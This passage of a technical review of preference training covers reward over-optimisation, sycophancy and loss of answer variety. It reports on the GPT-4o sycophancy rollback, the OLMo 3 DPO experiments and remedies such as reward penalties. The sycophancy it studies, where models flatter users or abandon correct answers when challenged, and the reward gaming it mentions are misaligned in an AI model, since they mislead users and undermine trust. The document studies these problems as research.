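where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further movement away from the base model has no more information to draw on. The logarithm grows slowly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises log M by only about 5%.

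Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M), a far better fit than growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) and log M fitted almost equally well. The labels came from an AI model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model, so the rule still needs testing on people's choices and in full training runs.

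In all these experiments, "true quality" means the gold model's score. If the gold model had rewarded flattery, that score would have risen as the trained model became more flattering. Over-optimisation in this sense measures how far the learned reward departs from the labellers' preferences, but not the leanings within those preferences. Collecting more comparisons helps the reward match the labellers, but it may also enlarge their leanings in the trained model. This is because a developer with a more accurate reward model can use a smaller β, which enlarges every preference the reward has learned correctly.

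### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and describes the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with details of the training.

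OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight of each signal influences how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably contributed to the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

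An invented example shows how changing only the weights can do this. Suppose that on some prompts the primary signal favours correction by 0.3 and the user ratings favour agreement by 0.5. If the ratings count for a quarter of the total, the combined reward favours correction by 0.1. If they count for half, it favours agreement by 0.1. For a base model that agrees 30% of the time, training with β = 0.2 would lower agreement to 21% in the first case and raise it to 41% in the second.

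Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that this makes rewards more sycophantic, because people tend to prefer a response that shares their mistaken belief. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with the conjecture but does not test it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the required pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

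The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers that users liked. A test based on the same preference as the reward will tend to score a stronger leaning as an improvement. The expert testers applied a different standard, OpenAI's written specification for how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

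The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions.

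These accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI changed and when, but weaker evidence of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once. Neither post reports how much more sycophantic the model became or what happened when the company removed only the user ratings. The episode still fits the theory well, including the idea that a second signal can limit a leaning until that signal's weight falls.

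### Sycophancy without a preference for agreement

The account so far assumes that the reward favours agreement, usually because labellers did. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophancy can also rise when the preferred responses are no more agreeable than the rejected ones.

They studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released the preference data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. To measure sycophancy, they asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They then challenged the answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophancy rate, the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, was 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning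 and 31.6% after DPO. It stayed at about that level after a final stage of training on checkable rewards.

For about half the pairs in the DPO data, the developers simply marked the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and the answer from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. For nearly all the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. No human labeller chose the responses. Blank and colleagues trained new versions to find out which part of the data mattered. They also tried six more challenges in which the user names a specific wrong option.

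| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Switched when challenged | Switched when the user named a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| DPO, all data | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| DPO, large model preferred to small | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| DPO, small model preferred to large | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| DPO, GPT-4.1's choices only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| Imitating the preferred responses | 21.3% | 98.2% |

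The large model changed its answers when challenged about 22 times as often as the small one. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became. DPO trains a model to be more like the source of the preferred responses and less like the source of the rejected ones. This apparently extends to how each source reacts to a challenge, even if the training examples contain no challenges.

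The researchers looked for a more ordinary explanation of the sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce the sycophancy, so the cause seems to be spread thinly through the data.

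This result challenges the claim that biased labels explain rising sycophancy, but it does not contradict Theorem 1. DPO defines its reward by the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the base model's, so any trait that grows in training is automatically correlated with the exponential of that reward. The result is relevant to where the reward gap comes from. Judged by its mixed pairs, the OLMo data should have made the model less sycophantic about false premises. But the link between mixed pairs and the reward gap assumes many comparisons for the prompt in question. The data had almost none in which a user disputes a correct answer, so the model's behaviour in those cases had to come from generalisation.

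The measurements can be interpreted in other ways. When the user named a wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time even before DPO, so the rate could hardly rise further. Several of the other challenges are commands to change the answer, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The trained model may therefore have picked up some obedience to instructions from the large model, which would fit the finding that larger models often switched more. The version trained with reversed labels also performed worse in general. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because more of its answers were too long to be scored.

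The effect also depends on how developers build their pairs. For Tülu 3, another open model, GPT-4o had judged responses from many sources, and sycophancy fell from 11.4% to 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with pairs from the large and small Qwen models, sycophancy rose to 27.0%. They did not test any trained model with more than 8 billion parameters, or training with a separate reward model.

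Sycophancy more than doubled even though no labeller's liking for agreement directly entered the OLMo comparisons. A rise in sycophancy after preference training therefore does not by itself show that labellers preferred it. Human preferences might still have contributed indirectly, since the large Qwen model may have learned to give way during its own preference training.

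## Why trained models give more similar answers

Language models usually give less varied answers after fine-tuning and preference training, which researchers call mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model wrote three stories beginning "Without a goodbye", all about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. Losing variety does no harm when a model stops giving wrong answers to a sum, but it matters more for stories, advice and political questions, where many different answers can be equally good.

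Zhang and colleagues attribute the similarity to the human preference labels. They argue that people prefer familiar text and that training amplifies this bias as it would any other. Other researchers point to the training objective, which can reduce variety even when the labels contain no such bias.

### A preference for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting pattern in preference data typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under a pretrained model, since such a model has learned which text is common. They then write the reward as

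r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well the response does the task, α is the weight of typicality, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every response to a prompt. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. For each response, they calculated the average log-probability per token under two large pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used the difference within each pair to predict which response was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM. When one response was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, it got the higher helpfulness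 rating about 59% of the time.

This shows that people rated typical responses higher, but not that they did so because the responses were typical. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and the regression did not control for length. Correctness is also a poor measure of quality in jokes and stories, where the loss of variety matters most.

The researchers also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred response was the more probable one. The share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, depending on the dataset and the pretrained model. It was lowest, at 52 to 56%, for summaries compared by people, and reached 58 to 60% for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was the judge. The tasks differ too much to compare these results directly, but the tendency to prefer more probable responses is clearly not limited to human judges.

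### How a tie-breaker becomes a favourite

Putting this reward into the exact solution for the trained model gives the term exp(α · log π_ref/β), which equals π_ref^(α/β). The noise ε(x) multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If labellers have no typicality bias, γ is 1 and equally good responses keep their relative probabilities. If α is positive, γ is above 1 and the common responses gain at the expense of the rare ones.

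Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives the trained model's probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. The first joke becomes the trained model's usual answer only because the base model already told it most often.

The measured α of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the regression used the average per token. With β = 0.1, using it would give γ = 6.7, and the first joke would make up 97% of the output. One standard deviation in the regression was about 0.62 per token, or 62 for a response of 100 tokens. If α were 0.57 for whole-response log-probability, a difference of that size would raise the more typical response's reward by 35 points,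 and it would practically never lose. In fact it lost about 41% of the time.

Dividing the estimate by the number of tokens converts it. For jokes of 20 tokens, α would be 0.0285 and γ about 1.29, which would raise the first joke's probability only from 50% to 55%. The effect is small because these jokes hardly differ in typicality per token. For two responses one standard deviation apart, the same β would still multiply the odds of the more typical one by about 33.

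Even these figures are rough, because the regression used ratings of single responses, and a reward model fitted to other comparisons may have a different scale. The conversion also gives responses of different lengths different exponents, so the formula no longer describes a uniform sharpening when lengths vary.

Another difficulty is that π_ref in the KL penalty is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with purely pretrained models, which may give different typicality scores. Also, if training only sharpened the distribution, the most probable of several equally good answers would stay the most probable. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that pretrained models and their chat versions had the same top answer in only 48% of cases. The tasks imply how likely each answer should be, so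 the answers were not always equally good, but sharpening alone cannot easily explain so many changes.

### What asking for several answers recovers

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five is a varied set.

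They tested this on poems, stories and jokes with several commercial and open models, drawing 30 responses for each topic. The table gives the average variety, measured as 100% minus the similarity between the responses' embeddings.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
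| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. Most of the gain came from asking for five answers at once, especially for jokes. When people rated the variety of pairs from 1 to 4, their ratings showed the same pattern for jokes, averaging 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, a plain list barely raised the rating (from 2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

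The researchers then compared the variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with that of its pretrained base model. After DPO, requests for one poem at a time retained 23.8% of the base model's variety, and verbalized sampling retained 66.8%. More capable models benefited more from verbalized sampling, while smaller ones sometimes wrote worse answers when asked for several.

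The probabilities a model states can be fairly accurate. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials closely matched how often the states appear in a public collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). But when asked directly for a state, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same mismatch and traces it to post-training.

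These results show that much of the variety is still in the model, but not why it stopped appearing. Asking for several answers could help whether the cause was the labels, the objective or the fine-tuning examples. The mathematical argument for the method proves that a list with probabilities can represent the base model's distribution, but not that a trained model will write such a list.

### Collapse without biased labels

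Xiao, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the RLHF objective itself can suppress minority preferences. Suppose 51% of labellers prefer response A to response B, and the reward model fits this split exactly. A's reward is then ln(51/49) ≈ 0.04 higher than B's. If the trained model writes A with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is B's reward plus 0.04 · p. Without a KL penalty, this is highest at p = 1, so the model always writes A even though 49% of labellers prefer B.

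With a KL penalty, a 51:49 split no longer has to become 100:0, but the outcome depends on the base model:

odds of A after training = odds of A in the base model × (labellers' odds for A)^(1/β)

Suppose labellers prefer A by 60 to 40, but the base model writes it only 20% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model's odds of writing A are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so it writes A 27% of the time. It still favours the response that most labellers rejected, even though the reward represents their preferences perfectly. A developer could choose a smaller β to reach 60% on this prompt, but other prompts would need other values. If the base model almost never writes one of the two responses, the trained model almost never writes it either, even if many labellers prefer it. The researchers call this extreme case preference collapse. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure does not remove the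 dependence on the base model.

The researchers drew two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how unevenly base models distribute probability. The models often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models were more evenly split. One likely reason is length, since each additional token lowers the probability of an exact response. Measuring the probability of exact responses also makes the comparison hard to interpret, because a model may be unlikely to write one particular sentence recommending tea, yet often recommend tea in other words.

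Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, which they call preference matching. Training then maximises

E [r(x, y) − log π(y|x)]

and the exact solution is π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), where the sum covers all possible responses. For any two responses, their relative probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model, so a 60:40 preference remains 60:40 whatever the base model did.

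Without the base model as an anchor, however, training can reward gibberish, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model is unreliable on them. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced unnatural text. The text's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable it is to a language model, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to responses to which the base model assigned a high enough probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

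Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B were both trained on HH-RLHF, then scored by the average KL divergence between each trained model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences, where zero is a perfect match. With β = 1, the modified method reduced the divergence from standard RLHF's 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. The advantage for Llama was smaller at β = 0.1, where the modified method's best result was 1.33, compared with 1.53 for standard RLHF.

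The improvement at β = 1 came with drawbacks. Llama's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The model matched the reward more closely, but its responses became less varied as measured by entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Standard RLHF was also a weak baseline at β = 1, because it had barely moved the model from its starting point and so had left the original imbalance in place.

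Later theoretical work also finds that the KL penalty does not reliably keep answers varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the penalty is weak or many answers earn the same reward, the optimal distribution itself is often concentrated on a few answers, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards similar answers to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards.

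### Where variety disappears during training

Both explanations concern preference training, but answers can lose much of their variety before it begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 through post-training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

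| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate reasoning written by just two other models. The developers then made the Instruct version by fine-tuning the Think model on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Preference training later removed more variety from the Instruct version, which had more left to lose, than from the Think version. Human typicality bias did not directly cause this loss, since no human labeller chose between the responses in OLMo 3's preference pairs.

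Zhang and colleagues report a similar early loss for Tülu 3. With single requests for poems, variety fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites researchers who traced one model's repetition of a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

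Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one of two programming tests. On creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63% of their variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The trained models also used more varied words to express more similar content. We would not expect this from a simple preference for familiar wording, although the pretrained model may have scored low on vocabulary partly because it repeated itself within answers.

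RL-Zero complicates the argument that the objective makes answers more similar, because its developers maximised reward with no KL penalty and it still kept 93% of its variety. But they trained most versions on checkable tasks, and those versions solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Harder optimisation might have reduced their variety further.

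Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two independent answers are the same. For three possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, this happens with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃². Dividing the model's result by the result for people gives a ratio above 1 when the model is more repetitive than people and below 1 when it is more varied. For example, if people told three jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model told them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time, the ratio would be about 1.7.

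On survey questions, three of the four instruction-tuned models tested had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming tasks, where the researchers measured the similarity of programs instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. The researchers also proved that a model cannot differ much from people on this measure if its distribution of answers is close enough to theirs.

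Training a model to match people's answers on one task can make it worse at another. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on people's answers to political survey questions. On new questions, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But the model lost its creative ability when Jo trained it on answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

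### Randomness crystallization

The process shows more clearly in tasks where no answer is better than another. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, to make 15 kinds of random choice, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. They worded each request in 100 ways, from formal to playful, and recorded the distribution of answers for each wording.

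The pretrained models' answer distributions varied widely with the wording of the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all wordings produced the same distribution, which closely matched one the pretrained model had already given for a particular wording. The researchers compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the answers further. The share falling on the seed distribution's main answers grew by a factor of about 1.43 for OLMo 2 and 1.28 for Tülu 3. Random numbers from 1 to 500 were an exception, perhaps because so many options made the seed hard to identify.

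The later concentration resembles the sharpening expected from typicality bias. Without that bias, a perfect reward would score all valid digits equally, and the exact KL solution would not change their relative probabilities. But real preference data probably contain few requests for random digits, so the sharpening may have spread from training on other prompts. The earlier collapse is harder to attribute to typicality bias in preference labels, because preference training had not begun. Because of that collapse, the base model's probabilities, which both mathematical accounts take as given, may already reflect a large loss of variety.

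### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test whether biased labels cause the loss of variety, researchers could start from one fine-tuned model and collect comparisons on prompts with many good answers. The answers compared would need to include good but unusual ones. Models seldom write these unprompted, partly because their responses tend to share one set of values. Independent judges would identify pairs of equal quality. The researchers would then train one reward model on the original labels and another on labels adjusted so that the more typical answer wins exactly half of these pairs.

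Next they would train copies of the language model against each reward, at several values of β. If typicality bias is the main cause, models trained with the adjusted labels should largely preserve the relative probabilities of equally good answers, which would stay near 50%, 30% and 20% in the joke example. If the objective is the main cause, the models' answers should still become less varied as β gets smaller, concentrating on whichever answer has a slightly higher reward, whether or not it is typical. Repeating the runs with preference matching would show how much of the remaining loss of variety comes from the KL penalty and the base model's imbalance.

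Researchers could build a third set of labels that favours unusual answers. If α were −β/2, γ would be 0.5 and the jokes' shares should move to about 42%, 32% and 26%. This increase in variety would be strong evidence for the typicality mechanism, since ordinary optimisation pressure would not be expected to cause it.

To test whether typicality bias in the labels makes answers more similar, researchers would have to measure the bias in the rewards as well as in the labels, because a reward model can favour common words that it learned in pretraining. They would also need to measure how varied the answers are before preference training, since supervised fine-tuning may already have reduced variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias and found a prompt that recovers variety, but they did not retrain a model with the bias removed from its labels.

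## Ways to weaken the labellers' leanings, and what they cost

Developers can try to weaken a leaning while people are labelling, when they compute the reward, or by taking the judgement from another source. Some remedies do not change the labellers' judgement. Negatively correlated sampling offers labellers a wider choice of values, and preference matching and verbalized sampling restore some variety to a model's answers. Most of the other remedies require someone to decide which leanings are errors, and correcting one leaning can strengthen another.

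### Asking a different question

Knox and colleagues found that people who compared clips of a delivery game judged the decisions in them more than the rewards collected. A developer could respond by changing the mathematical model to fit how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried changing how people choose to fit the model. They taught participants the game's rewards beforehand, so the researchers knew which choices each model predicted.

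In the first study, participants saw either each clip's total reward or its regret, the amount lost through poor decisions. Their choices moved significantly towards the preference model based on that number. This is only a proof of principle, since a developer who could calculate those numbers would not need labels. In the second study, the researchers trained ten people to calculate total reward and ten to calculate regret, and both groups followed their model more closely than ten untrained people did.

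The third study changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per version. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards the total-reward model. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly increase the fit with the regret model. In a follow-up with random events, a question meant to favour a third model shifted choices significantly towards the regret model instead, so rewording can have unintended effects.

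Labels that fitted the model better did not always produce a better reward. Training people to calculate regret improved the learned reward, but training them to calculate total reward made it worse than the one learned from untrained people's labels. Training also takes effort. When participants learned a method in one game and then labelled clips from another, the regret group's labels fitted the regret model no better than untrained people's did. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating than the total-reward group.

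These methods matter most for long tasks, because the models of preference largely coincide when people compare single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not try to reduce labellers' preference for answers that are long or agree with the user, but their result on wording suggests an inexpensive experiment for chatbots. Researchers could ask some labellers which answer they prefer and others which is more accurate, then check whether the second group is less likely to choose answers that agree with the user.

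### Separating the author from the judge

Labellers might favour responses that agree with a false belief because agreeing seems kinder, or because they hold the belief themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that the second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. The paper conjectures that this "author-coupled" labelling produces more sycophantic rewards and models than labelling by independent people.

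It offers no experiment, and the evidence from existing datasets is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and they strongly favoured agreement with unsound moral claims. The workers who produced HH-RLHF also wrote their own prompts, but they favoured such agreement only slightly. Perhaps they were less invested because they were doing a job rather than asking about their own lives. A direct test would show the same pairs of responses to the author of the prompt and to a stranger.

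Independent labelling has a drawback too, because a labeller who didn't write the prompt has to guess what its author needed, as InstructGPT's labellers did. It also wouldn't remove the other reason for favouring agreement, since that labeller may still prefer the kinder answer.

### Finding the biased labels

Filtering out inconsistent labellers removes everything those people contributed. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for individual labels to correct or remove. Their method needs a small set of comparisons that the developer trusts. For each label d in the training data, it estimates

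influence(d) = −∇L_trusted · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

where ℓ(d) is the reward model's loss on that label, L_trusted is its loss on the trusted set, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the label slightly more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted comparisons.

The researchers planted biases in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The method detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. At the same false-positive rate, it found more of them than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

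With an AUC of 0.711, people would still have to check many labels. The method could, for example, catch 60% of the biased labels while wrongly flagging 30% of the others. In a dataset of this size, only about 375 of the nearly 4,700 flagged labels, or 8%, would then be biased. A developer who deleted everything flagged would mostly delete sound labels, so the method is better suited to choosing which labels people should review.

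The other requirements are modest. About 50 trusted comparisons were enough, and the computation took around 11 hours for 100,000 labels. But the biases were artificial, created by a program that flips labels. Real labellers who like agreement probably choose it more selectively, and their choices may be harder to distinguish from sound ones.

### Penalising agreement

A developer can also leave the labels alone and subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that show an unwanted trait. Theorem 6 of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives the smallest correction that stops agreement with a false belief from rising above the base model's rate. For a prompt x that expresses such a belief, the corrected reward is

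r_corr(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

where A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. The size of the penalty is

λ(x) = max{0, β · ln(m₁/m₀)}

As before, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its corrections. Training increases agreement when m₁ is larger than m₀. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), so the two averages become equal when λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training reduces agreement without a penalty, so λ is zero.

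The corrected model stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced, while agreeing no more often than the base model. The correction penalizes every agreeing response equally, so the better-written ones still outrank the worse ones.

In the earlier example, the base model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.405 more than every correction. A penalty of 0.405 keeps agreement at 30%, where it would otherwise rise to 76% at β = 0.2. If agreeing responses still score 0.405, but 1% of the corrections score 2 and the rest 0, the penalty is 0.34 at β = 1. At β = 0.2 it is zero, because the high-scoring corrections already bring agreement below 30%. The right penalty therefore depends on how hard the developer plans to optimise.

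The theorem's penalty stops agreement from rising but does not remove the sycophancy already in the base model. Applying it also takes a lot of computation, because estimating m₁ and m₀ requires many sampled responses for each prompt, and a penalty calculated for one prompt may not suit the next. The paper therefore also describes a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps only the average rate of agreement steady.

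The average rate of agreement can stay the same while the rates on different kinds of prompt change a lot. Suppose the base model agrees 30% of the time on two equally common kinds of prompt, and the reward for agreeing is 0.8 higher than for not agreeing on the first kind but no higher on the second. With β = 0.2, a penalty of about 0.57 for agreeing on either kind keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 58% on the first kind and falls to 2% on the second.

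Both versions need a detector that recognises false beliefs and agreement with them. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse one through emphasis. The model can learn to exploit any errors the detector makes during training. The paper does not train a model with its penalty, so any harm to the model's other abilities is unknown.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested the general idea earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used about 400 examples to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic a response was. Because a probe trained only on opinion questions would have penalised all agreement, they included examples in which the user was right. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, weighted so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward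 did.

To measure sycophancy, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems and compared how positive it was when the user claimed to like the poem and when the user claimed to dislike it. In best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses, picking from more responses made this difference larger under the original reward and smaller under the corrected one. They did not test the penalty with reinforcement learning, which might find weaknesses in the probe that choosing among 32 responses would not.

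Fein and colleagues, by contrast, could not remove unwarranted agreement without side effects. The difference may lie in the task. Whether a poem is good has no checkable answer, so a test on poems cannot show whether the correction also penalises deserved agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* avoids this problem in theory by applying its penalty only where the user is wrong, but doing so in practice would require a way to detect when the user is wrong.

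*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a correction applied while training the reward model. When the researchers contaminated the training data with a sycophantic phrase, the corrected model was usually more accurate than a standard one. A fixed phrase is probably easier to isolate than ordinary flattery.

### Correcting for length and style

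Length is easier to correct because a program can count it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a method from 2024 that splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, then discards the length part before training the language model.

Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models instead. They gave each model correct answers to school mathematics problems in short and wordy versions, and took the average difference between its internal activations for the two as the direction p that represents wordiness. They then replaced each activation h by

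h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. In the older model they tested, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across five models on a general test, RewardBench 2, slipped only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

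The same correction reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, but it could remove useful information. The researchers measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence and whether its answer was correct. After the correction, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A half-strength correction did not harm the second model, so the developer has to tune the strength for each model.

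Corrections for different biases can also interfere with each other. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes adjusting individual neurons to reduce several style biases, mostly without losing accuracy. For a bias concerning paragraphs, however, accuracy fell on examples where the bias was absent, possibly because the corrections interacted.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

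Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that such interference is a general risk. When the reward stops favouring one trait, training still pushes the model to score well, and the model can do so by showing more of another trait that the reward favours.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a public reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and a developer who checked only those would have missed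 the drop in trivia accuracy.

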